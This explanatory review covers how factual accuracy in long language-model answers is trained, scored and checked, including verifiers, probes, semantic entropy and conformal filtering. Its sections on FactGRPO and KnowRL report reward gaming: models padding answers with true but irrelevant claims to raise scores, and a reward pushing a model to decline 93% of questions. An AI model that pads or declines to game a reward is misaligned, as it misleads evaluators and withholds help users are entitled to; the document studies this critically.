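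| Model | Biographies | Biographies, irrelevant claims removed | Alpaca-Fact | Alpaca-Fact, irrelevant claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

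*Factual precision, from Amatya and colleagues.*

None of the methods gave a substantial gain. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because its answers were typically about three words long and averaged 0.4 supported claims. With irrelevant claims excluded, FactGRPO slightly raised F1@20 on biographies (from 32.5 to 34.2 out of 100), but the gain was no longer statistically significant at *K* = 23. On TruthfulQA's short questions, FactGRPO and FAITH did much worse than the original model.

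The methods could still work, because the study tested each one in only a single training run, on one small model, and changed only a small set of added parameters. FactGRPO ran for about a tenth of its original training steps. A full run might still achieve the gain its developers had reported, a rise in biography precision from 25.9% to 47.1%.

Amatya and colleagues separately tested the publicly released KnowRL model on 500 SimpleQA questions. Its score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, roughly as its developers had reported, but this gain is misleading because the score excludes questions the model declined. The share of declined questions rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The model's factual knowledge did not increase, though it also gave far fewer wrong answers, which may be an improvement for users.

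KnowRL's reward encourages small models to decline SimpleQA questions. The reward is 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 1 for declining. If an answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward for answering is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, which is better than declining only when *p* is above two-thirds. A small model is almost never that likely to be right about SimpleQA's obscure facts.

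### Rewards for true but irrelevant claims

FactGRPO uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. If an answer has *T* claims, of which *S* are supported, its reward is

> *S* / (1 + *T*) + *a* × log(1 + *S*) + *b* × *J*

Here *J* is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. In the released settings, *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.1, so the first term dominates. A true claim counts the same in that term whether or not it is relevant to the question.

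Suppose an answer makes five claims about the right person and three are supported. The first term is 3/6, or 0.5. Adding ten true statements about the person's profession raises it to 13/16, or 0.81, although the reader learns nothing more about the person. The judge's preference counts for at most 0.1, which is too little to offset the gain from padding.

In one of the study's examples, the prompt asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model wrote that it might not have any information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil, and named some famous designers. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. If the model had said only that it did not know him, the answer would have contained no claims and scored zero on that term. In another example, the model was asked about a humorist called Shaolin, described the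 Shaolin Temple in China, and scored 0.84.

These examples show that the reward favors padding, but they don't show that training increased padding. About 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies contained at least one true but irrelevant claim, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that wrote long answers. The short training run may have been too weak to have much effect.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which introduced FactGRPO, provides stronger evidence. When the researchers trained a model without the relevance term, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons, and they suspected that the model was adding less relevant facts. With the relevance term, the figure rose to 54.4%, and precision was 23 points higher than the original model's. When they also added a large reward for the number of supported claims, the model made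 88% more claims than the original and was still 22 points more precise, but the judge preferred its answers only 45.7% of the time. A large gain in precision can therefore come with answers that are better or worse for the reader.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, rewarded a small Qwen model only when every sentence in an answer was supported. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but the average answer shrank from 16 factual sentences to 12 and covered fewer of the required points on a checklist. Rewarding only checklist coverage raised the average to 36 factual sentences but lowered the share of fully supported answers to 10%.

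Part of that difference arises because longer answers have more sentences that could be unsupported. If 92% of sentences are supported and errors are independent, 37% of 12-sentence answers are fully supported but only 5% of 36-sentence answers are. As a compromise, the researchers weighted support at 0.5, the checklist at 0.4 and relevance at 0.1. This raised the share of fully supported answers to 27%. The gain in accuracy was smaller, but it did not come from writing less, and coverage also improved.

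*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar but weak pattern on HealthBench. Answers that met more of the criteria requiring specific content also made more claims (a correlation of 0.17) and slightly more incorrect ones (0.07), while the error rate hardly changed. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that faithfulness scores favor copied text in systems that answer from supplied documents. Earlier research on AI search engines found that answers with more precise citations copied more and seemed less useful to readers.

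### The same answers with different scores

Amatya and colleagues also scored the same answers in several ways, and most of these scoring choices changed the results more than the training methods did.

| Change in the scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Run VeriScore a second time | Identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers |
| Remove irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact |
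| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results | Precision falls by about 20 points, and the methods change order |
| Raise *K* from 5 to 29 | The original model's F1@*K* on biographies falls from 44 to 33 |
| Use a different LLM judge for short answers | Up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA change |

*The second and third rows leave out FAITH, whose answers were too short.*

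Changing the evidence source had the largest effect. The Wikipedia articles supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search supported. FactGRPO was slightly less precise than the original model when scored against web evidence but significantly more precise when scored against Wikipedia, so a developer could report an improvement or no improvement from the same answers, depending on the evidence used.

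VeriScore also counted near-duplicate claims separately. From one biography it extracted both that a woman was "a community leader" and that she was "an community leader", and gave credit for each. From another it extracted song titles with no claim attached and labeled them supported.

To check VeriScore's labels, two of the researchers independently labeled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims they both assessed for support. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. VeriScore's "supported" verdicts are therefore much more reliable than its "unsupported" ones.

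Such errors make precision look too low. The original Llama model had a precision of about 35% on biographies. Out of 100 claims, VeriScore would accept 35, of which about 34 are supported, and reject 65, of which about 23 are also supported, so the corrected precision would be about 57%. This is a rough estimate because the audit left out the claims the two people disagreed on, which are probably the hardest.

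The relevance filter has a similar bias. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the real loss of precision from irrelevant claims is probably smaller than 4 to 15 points.

The way a scorer splits text and presents it to the verifier greatly affects the score. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, scored the same biographies from 12 models in different ways, always with the same small model as the verifier. The average score was 33% when the verifier saw only short claims such as "He was a director", and 61.5% when they rewrote each sentence to stand alone, split it into claims and gave the verifier the full sentence as context.

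### Specialists and planted errors

An audit of 300 claims depends on careful people being able to label them correctly. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can do this for claims in deep research reports. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student proposed six research questions, and AI systems wrote reports on them. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking and labeled about 40 important or risky claims from each.

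About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, including 143 in the main test set. The researchers had altered 120 of those 143 to contain an error, such as a wrong citation, a reversed cause and effect, or a finding that went beyond its evidence. The other 23 were accurate claims that the researchers had checked against their sources. The students knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

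Working alone, the specialists correctly labeled 87 of the 143 planted claims (60.8%). Labeling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, but the specialists did not know that 120 of the claims were false. Since only 23 claims were accurate, at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes were errors they failed to catch.

The result means that a benchmark based on one specialist's first reading may contain many wrong labels. Specialists may still be able to recognize errors in their own field, but checking one difficult claim can take hours, and attention fades over a long report. Adding a second specialist might not help, because in the researchers' pilot study, people slightly outside their own area tended to defer to the first reader.

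### The audit-then-score procedure

Huang and colleagues propose that specialists should review disputes instead of labeling each claim once:

1. Specialists label all the claims without help. Their labels form the first version of the benchmark.
2. A fact-checking agent, a model that searches the web over several steps, labels the same claims.
3. Wherever the agent disagrees with the benchmark, it submits its own verdict with evidence and reasons.
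4. A specialist compares the agent's case with the existing one and changes the label only if the agent's is stronger.
5. The researchers score the agent against the updated labels.
6. A stronger agent begins the next round.

Accuracy on the planted claims rose over four rounds, from 60.8% in the first, unaided round to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

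| Specialist's first label | Agent's label | Planted claims | Correct after the first audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

*Counts that follow from the percentages in Huang and colleagues.*

The specialists kept the right label in 19 of the 23 cases where the agent was wrong, so they did not simply accept what it proposed. The agent alone was right about 73% of the claims, and the audited labels were more accurate than either the agent's or the specialists' own.

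No group of specialists rechecked the claims without an agent, so some of the improvement could come from the second look itself. But the audit corrected none of the 16 labels that the specialist and the agent both got wrong at first. A second look probably achieved little without new evidence, although these may also have been the hardest claims.

The project took more than 400 hours of expert time for 944 claims. On the test set, the first round of labeling took about two-thirds of the expert time. The audits that followed took less because the number of claims that needed a specialist's attention fell from 621 to 361, 247 and then 182.

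### A gain over SAFE and the risk of drift

The researchers then used the audited labels to test automatic fact-checkers, including their own, DeepFact-Eval. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context, plans several searches, summarizes the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about details missing from the summaries. All the systems in this table ran on GPT-4.1.

| Fact-checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Cost per claim |
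|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten related claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

About 60% of the test claims are supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have done better than SAFE or VeriScore. Both reject claims they cannot confirm from short search extracts, and this approach works less well for technical claims than for simple facts about a person.

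DeepFact-Eval is probably much better than SAFE on this material, but the comparison is biased in its favor because versions of DeepFact-Eval proposed the label changes in the last two audits. Its accuracy was 84.6% on SciFact and 82.0% on Factcheck-Bench, two older datasets whose labels it had not influenced. These estimates rose to 94.7% and 93.0% after people reviewed the cases where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels. But this kind of review can only raise a score, because it leaves out cases where the checker and the label agree and are both wrong.

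The same weakness could make the labels drift toward the answers of the models being scored. If an agent makes the same mistake as a specialist, there is no dispute, so nobody reviews the label. If the agent argues well for a wrong answer, the auditor may accept it, as happened with four planted claims in the first audit. Later models that search and reason like the agent would then score higher without being more accurate.

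Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and plan to have agents do most future auditing. Specialists would audit the benchmark again once more than 5% of its labels had changed. Before that point, drift could raise a favored model's score by up to five percentage points. The planted claims offer some protection because their answers are fixed, but they contain only the kinds of error the researchers thought of.

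### Equal accuracy and different rankings

A scorer with some wrong labels could still rank models correctly if its mistakes affected all of them equally. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found that this is often not the case. They tested five verifiers on 11 datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim. The two best verifiers, GPT-4 Turbo and a smaller model called Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had almost the same balanced accuracy, 76% and 77%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects.)

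Two verifiers can have the same balanced accuracy and still produce very different error rates for the same model. Suppose verifier A accepts 60% of supported claims and rejects 90% of unsupported ones, while verifier B accepts 90% and rejects 60%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 75%. If 10% of the model's claims are unsupported, the measured error rate would be 45% with A and 15% with B.

On a set of meeting and interview summaries, some of the real verifiers overestimated every model's error rate, and others underestimated every model's. As a verifier, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated one model's claim-level error rate by about 13 percentage points and its summary-level error rate by about 30.

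On average, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of models and Bespoke-MiniCheck misjudged 20%, either by finding a significant difference that the human labels did not show or by missing one that they did. No verifier ranked a significantly worse model as significantly better.

The verifiers also relied heavily on shared wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the document's words, and they often rejected accurate paraphrases. Such a verifier could miss a change from "may" to "must" in a sentence copied from a contract. If developers use these verifiers as rewards in training, this bias also encourages models to copy.

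One remedy is to label some claims by hand and adjust the verifier's cutoff until its estimated error rate matches the rate from the human labels. Godbole and Jia did this with one model's answers and applied the new cutoff to other models' answers. On one set of questions and answers, this reduced the average error in the estimated rate from 14.4 to 3.4 percentage points. Choosing the cutoff with the best balanced accuracy instead raised the average error to 20.2 points, so the best cutoff for judging individual claims may be a bad one for estimating error rates. The verifiers they tested are now old, but anyone can repeat the procedure with a newer one.

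### True statements in a misleading order

All of these scorers check claims one at a time, so they can miss a false relationship between true claims. In an invented example, a clinical note reads, "The patient developed a rash. She then took amoxicillin." If she actually took the drug first, both events are real, but the reversed order hides a possible allergy.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built MontageLie, a benchmark of texts that present true events in a misleading order. They started with 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes. A model listed the events in each summary, software shuffled them, and the model wrote a fluent story in the new order. In one example, Mike is violent toward Amy, who later leaves him and goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, which suggests that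 it provoked the violence.

They then measured how often a scorer gave the accurate text a higher score than the misleading one. Random guessing would score 50%. FActScore scored 50.5%, because nearly all the separate claims in both versions are true. The best existing method, which asked GPT-4o mini to judge the whole text at once, scored 64.2%.

Their own scorer, DoveScore, checks the order as well. It separates events from descriptions and calculates

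> Score = *α* × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − *α*) × (share of descriptions supported)

where *α* is the proportion of facts that are events, and the order score is one minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. The note about the rash has two events and one pair, which is reversed, so its score is zero. FActScore would give it 100%.

In practice, DoveScore reached only 65.3%. The same reversal also lowers the order score less in longer texts. In a note with ten events, only one of 45 pairs would be wrong, and the score would be 98%.

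MontageLie doesn't show how often models mislead in this way by accident, because the researchers made its texts misleading on purpose. They also used small or older models as judges, and the leading models of late 2026 may do better. But even a better verifier can't detect a misleading order of events if the procedure removes that order before the claims reach the verifier.

### Partial credit and whole sentences

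Two proposals from August 2026 try to keep more of the context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) splits a complex claim into a core statement and its qualifiers. In the paper's example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments," the core is the population figure, and the year and the exclusion are qualifiers. VeriScore treats the sentence as one claim, so a wrong year would make it score zero. TriQua scores the three parts separately, so it would identify the year as wrong and give the sentence two-thirds.

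On 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, and VeriScore's by 9.0. The gain is small, and part of it may come from the test itself, because the human annotators had also split the text into small facts, so a scorer that gives partial credit is likely to match them better.

Partial credit is also a poor guide to safety. If a discharge summary tells a patient to take 10 mg of methotrexate daily instead of weekly, the drug and dose are right and only the frequency is wrong. A score of two-thirds would be misleading, although knowing which part was wrong would help a pharmacist.

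Splitting may be unnecessary for short claims. When Liu and colleagues gave a strong model the evidence and asked it to check each claim whole, it did slightly better than TriQua (86.2 against 85.9 on a 100-point measure that combines precision and recall). With a smaller model, the difference was about four points. TriQua does worse partly because a mistake about any one part makes it reject the whole claim.

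*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only complicated sentences. Its software first maps the links between the people, things and dates in a sentence. If the links form one compact network, a model checks the whole sentence against search results. If the network is spread out or falls into separate pieces, the model checks each link, rewrites the unclear parts as new claims and searches again for those.

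With GPT-4o mini, ElementCheck checked about 18 sentences per answer, while VeriScore checked 34 claims and SAFE checked 94. On the 2,468 sentences that both ElementCheck and VeriScore covered, balanced accuracy was about the same when the only labels were supported and not supported (73.8% for ElementCheck and 74.4% for VeriScore). ElementCheck was better at separating contradicted sentences from those that the evidence did not settle, and with all three labels its balanced accuracy was 57%, compared with 52% for VeriScore.

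The second search raised the share of unsupported sentences that the software caught from 16% to 52% in a version that treated every sentence the same way. Retrieving twice as many search results without a second check did not help. The full version with GPT-4o mini caught 56% of unsupported sentences and missed 44%.

A stronger model caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. With GPT-5.1, ElementCheck caught 80% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flagged a third of the supported ones. About 19 in 100 sentences in this test were unsupported, so ElementCheck would flag about 42 in every 100, and only 15 of those would be real errors.

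## Checking individual outputs before they are used

A scorer's mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel in a model's average score, but not for a person checking a single document. If the scorer wrongly rejects a true claim on page 2 of a legal brief, the false claim it accepted on page 9 still goes undetected.

### Sixteen flags in a report of 120 claims

Suppose a model writes a report with 120 claims, six of them false, and a verifier catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

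| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.8 | 11.4 | 16.2 |
| Not flagged | 1.2 | 102.6 | 103.8 |

*Expected numbers.*

The verifier flags about 16 claims, about five of which are false, and misses about one false claim. If someone corrects every false claim it flags, the share of false claims in the report falls from 5% to about 1%. But if the verifier catches each error independently, its chance of catching all six is only 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or 26%, so about three-quarters of such reports would still contain a false claim.

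A lawyer can use the flags to decide what to read first, but can't treat the other 104 claims as cleared. A clinician may also start to dismiss the flags, because two out of three are false alarms, and the missed error could be the one about a dose. A sensible rule for both is to check every claim that could cause serious harm, flagged or not, and then the remaining flagged claims. If 20 of the 120 claims could cause serious harm and the flags are spread evenly, the reviewer has about 34 claims to check.

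Flags also become less informative as models improve. If only one of the 120 claims were false, the same verifier would raise about 13 flags, and at most one would mark a false claim.

### Search-based verifiers and a faster version

VeriScore and similar tools are slow because they look up and verify each claim separately. According to *VeriFastScore*, a typical response of 14 sentences yields 23 claims, so VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract claims, 23 searches and 23 more calls to verify them.

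VeriFastScore searches for evidence on each sentence of a response instead of each claim, then puts all the results, about 4,000 tokens of short extracts, into one prompt with the response. A small model (Llama 3.1 8B) trained on VeriScore's output then lists and labels the claims in a single pass. GPT-4o, given only three examples, did much worse at the same task and found no claims in 29% of the responses.

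| | Searching | Extracting and verifying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 21.4 seconds | 83.0 seconds | 104.4 seconds |
| VeriFastScore | 13.5 seconds | 9.5 seconds | 23.0 seconds |

By these averages, the new tool is about 4.5 times as fast. The paper reports a factor of 6.6, which may be the average of the speedups for individual responses.

VeriScore's scores for 12 language models had a correlation of 0.94 with the faster tool's scores, so the faster tool is a good substitute for ranking models. It is a weaker substitute for checking a single text, because it gave the same label as VeriScore to 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different label to about 18% and left out 15%. At that rate, it would miss 18 claims in a report of 120.

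Some disagreements between VeriFastScore and VeriScore come from VeriScore's errors. For example, one response said that unpredictable weather in a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, but VeriScore extracted the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms and labeled it unsupported. Because VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's labels, it may also have learned to reject true claims. It gives no reasons for its labels, so a reviewer has to investigate each flag from the beginning.

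Slower verifiers can be more accurate. DeepFact's agent comes close to the error rates in the example above, but at $1.16 per claim, checking the report would cost about $139.

### Asking the model again

Other methods use no outside evidence. They ask the model the same question several times, on the theory that it will repeat what it knows and vary what it makes up. The best-known measure is **semantic entropy**, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Nature* in 2024. Software groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates

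> *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all give the same starting dose in different words, *H* is 0. If six give one dose, three give another and one gives a third, *H* is about 0.9 (using natural logarithms), which suggests that the model is guessing.

For a long answer, the software first has to turn each claim into a question. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, a February 2026 comparison by researchers at CVS Health, found that this often fails. The software might turn the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" into the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model can give a different correct answer each time and appear unsure.

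A simpler method did much better. The model writes ten more answers to the original prompt, and a small second model estimates the probability that each answer supports a given claim. The claim's confidence score is the average of the ten probabilities. A third method builds a network linking the claims to the answers that support them and scores each claim by how central it is in the network.

The researchers compared the methods by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.50. The ranges below cover five models from Google, OpenAI and Meta.

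| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Support from other answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Network of claims and answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Questions made from claims (includes semantic entropy) | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

*Best version of each method for each model.*

The low scores for questions may partly reflect how finely the researchers split the text. Farquhar and colleagues used larger units that could contain several claims, and got better results.

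Deleting the claims with the lowest scores can make a text substantially more accurate. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 original claims, this removed about 23 false ones and 27 true ones, leaving about five false claims among the other 50.

Repeated sampling has two weaknesses that a better scoring formula would not fix. A model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it every time, so the misconception gets a high confidence score. A true but obscure detail may get a low score because the other answers don't mention it. The method also requires several extra answers for each one it checks, although more than five added little in the February comparison.

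### Probes that read a model's activations

A **probe** is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as they appear. For each token *i*, the probe calculates

> *p<sub>i</sub>* = σ(**w** · **h**<sub>*i*</sub> + *b*)

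where **h**<sub>*i*</sub> is the list of numbers from a layer near the end of the model, **w** and *b* are learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The score of a name or date is the highest score of any token in it, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

The researchers got training examples by having models write long answers on subjects including court cases and medicine. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web and marked each name, date or citation as supported or not. A stronger version of the probe also slightly adjusts the model, using a technique called LoRA.

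| Method | Long factual answers | Long health answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 39% | 26% | 55% |
| Simple probe | 65% | 65% | 86% |
| Probe with LoRA | 72% | 71% | 95% |

*Share of hallucinated items caught in Llama 3.3 70B's answers when each method wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.*

The best probe is therefore slightly worse than the verifier in the example. If it did as well on whole claims as on names and dates, it would catch about four of the six false claims and raise 11 false alarms. The probe needs no search and adds almost no delay. However, good results on trivia don't reliably predict good results on long answers, and probes trained only on short answers also did clearly worse on long ones.

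The labels limit how well anyone can measure the probe's accuracy. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labeling method caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Some of the probe's apparent false alarms may therefore be real errors, and some of its apparent successes may be mistakes.

Probes also have trouble detecting false relationships between real things. The incorrect claim "Pierre Curie shared the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" contains a real person, year and prize, so no single name or date is invented. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limit and consider their probes too unreliable for high-stakes use. When they used a probe to stop a model from answering short questions it was likely to get wrong, they had to lose about half of the correct answers to reduce hallucinations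 meaningfully.

A law firm can't read the activations of a commercial model it uses over the internet, but it could run the finished text through an open model that has a probe. In tests on five open models, a probe's AUC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's text than on its own model's text. Probes did worse on text from larger models, which may store facts that the smaller model lacks.

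### Deleting claims until an error bound holds

None of these scores says how low is too low. **Conformal** methods choose the cutoff from examples that people have already checked, and they come with a mathematical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply the idea to language models as follows:

1. Collect *n* questions and the model's answers, split the answers into claims and have people label every claim. This is the calibration set.
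2. Give each claim a confidence score, for instance by counting how often it reappears in five other answers.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff that would delete every false claim. It lies just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
4. Choose a tolerated error rate *α*. Sort the *n* cutoffs from lowest to highest and take number (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below this cutoff and join the rest into a text.

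With 50 labeled answers and *α* = 0.1, step 4 gives 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the method uses the 46th-lowest cutoff. The guarantee is

> P(every remaining claim in the new answer is correct) ≥ 1 − *α*.

If the cutoffs all differ, the probability is also at most 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1), or about 92% in this case, so the method doesn't delete far more than it needs to.

The guarantee requires the new question and the calibration questions to be *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same source and that their order doesn't matter. The labels must also be right, and joining the claims must not add or remove any. *α* must be at least 1/(*n* + 1), so a 95% target requires at least 19 labeled answers and a 99% target at least 99.

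Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. In biographies, removing about half the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to 80%. One shortened biography, of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, lost a date of birth and an award nomination but kept the main facts of Valpy's career. On mathematics problems, removing only a tenth of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points.

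The probability is an average over random choices of both the calibration set and the new question. With a small calibration set, the actual rate can be well above or below the target. In these tests, its standard deviation was about nine percentage points. The rate can also differ between subjects. For example, 80% of questions might concern common diseases and the rest rare ones. If 98% of the answers about common diseases and only 58% of those about rare diseases are fully correct, the overall rate is still 90%. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that provides guarantees for separate groups of questions.

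The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses labels from an automatic verifier in a test on 60 questions. A method that uses such labels guarantees only that the verifier would accept every remaining claim, not that the claims are true.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the conditions fail. When they calibrated the method on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a small Qwen model, the share of fully correct answers fell below the target, most of all in mathematics. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in new answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set restored the target but left many more answers empty.

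An empty answer contains no false claims, so it satisfies the guarantee. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how many answers still contain at least one claim and how many still answer the question. A hospital should ask for both figures before buying such a system. It should also check which claims the system deletes, because the guarantee doesn't cover omissions. If the warning about metformin and kidney disease gets a low confidence score, the method may remove it and leave the rest of the advice.

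### How detectors do on unfamiliar tasks

A detector that works on one kind of text may do badly on another. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, October 2026) compares seven detectors on 6,461 texts from six tasks, including summaries, biographies and translations. People marked the hallucinated words in each text, and the detectors received a reference document to compare it with. The score is F1, which combines the share of the detector's flagged words that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated words that it flags.

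| Detector | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth detector | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| PsiloQA | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 mini with a written instruction | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

*Selected results from Huang and Lane.*

The first two detectors were trained on RAGTruth's training examples and do well on its test examples, but their scores fall by more than half on summaries from another dataset. Hallucinations appeared in 96% of PsiloQA's training examples, so it flags far too much when they are rare. GPT-5 mini, a language model with no special training for the task, was the most consistent. Buyers should therefore test a detector on their own documents, with errors about as common as they are in real work.

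Letting a model reason before it answers raised the overall score of all three models tested this way, although some scores on individual tasks fell. The small model Qwen3-4B often flagged something in texts that had no marked hallucinations, but reasoning raised its average score on those texts from 0.13 to 0.67. If each of those texts scores 1 when the model flags nothing and 0 otherwise, it still raised a false alarm in about a third of them with reasoning.

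GPT-5 mini flagged text that overlapped with 75% of the passages human labelers had marked as hallucinations. GPT-5.4 then examined the 2,524 passages that GPT-5 mini had missed and attributed 64% of them to labeling mistakes. If those verdicts and the other labels are correct, GPT-5 mini found about 89% of the real hallucinations. But nobody checked GPT-5.4's verdicts by hand, and a model may attribute too many disagreements between people and another model to human error. Many of the remaining misses were subtle, such as a statement slightly broader than its source.

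Huang and Lane did not test sampling methods or probes. *SHAM-Bench* also includes many texts from before the current generation of models, with cruder errors than a detector would meet today. *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another benchmark, which concentrates on facts that depend on each other across a long text. The paper's detector links those facts in a graph, so it can look for conflicts between distant statements that a claim-by-claim check would miss.

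### Medical errors and the wrong evidence

SHAM-Bench gives every detector a reference document, but in real use the software has to find one and may find the wrong one. *MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters. The benchmark has 646 pairs of answers to medical questions. GPT-4o rewrote each original answer, then inserted one small factual error into a copy. In one pair, the correct answer reports increased mortality in people *with* head injuries, and the altered one reports it in people *without* them.

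Rewriting both the true and the false answers makes them harder to tell apart by writing style alone. In an earlier dataset, people had written the true answers and a model had written the false ones, so a program that looked only at surface features of the writing could tell them apart 80% to 88% of the time. On MedFabric, where both were rewritten, the same approach scored between 31% and 56%.

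| Evidence given to the detector | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The correct passage | 68% to 91% |
| None | 57% to 60% |
| A wrong passage | as low as about 35% |

*Results for GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen3-4B. Macro F1 averages the scores for true and false answers, and random guessing gives about 50%.*

Both models did worse with a wrong passage than with none. A benchmark that always supplies the right passage therefore shows the best a detector can do, and a hospital whose search tool sometimes retrieves a study of a different patient group should expect worse results. Even with the right passage, a small model built to judge whether one text supports another scored only 57%. Chen and colleagues had found that such models filter biographies as well as much larger ones do, but that finding doesn't carry over to one-word medical errors.

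Reversed negations, as in the head injury example, were the hardest to catch. A representative detector found 59% of them, compared with 76% of wrong numbers. A retrieved passage usually contains the right number, but a negation can reverse a sentence without changing any of its medical terms.

Kwok and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard that withholds a verdict when the passage shares few important words with the question. In a test where half of the passages were wrong, it raised macro F1 from 61% to 74% on the cases that still received a verdict. About 99% of those cases had the right passage, so the safeguard must have sent at least about half of all cases to a person. It worked well partly because the wrong passages were plainly off topic. A passage about the right drug but the wrong patients would share many words with the question and could pass.

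The overall scores are lower than they would be for ordinary errors. The researchers kept only errors that a model had already failed to detect, and when people reviewed 120 of the pairs, they found that about 14% of the supposed errors were unsupported additions rather than clearly false statements.

### What a human check costs and catches

All of these methods leave the final decision to a person. Earlier studies give some idea of how long that takes.

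| Recorded pace | All 120 claims | 16 flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes per claim (HalluHard's students) | 10 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 12 minutes per sentence (FACTORY's annotators) | 24 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 25 minutes per claim (DeepFact's specialists, including audits) | 50 hours | 6.7 hours |

*Approximate times, treating a sentence as one claim.*

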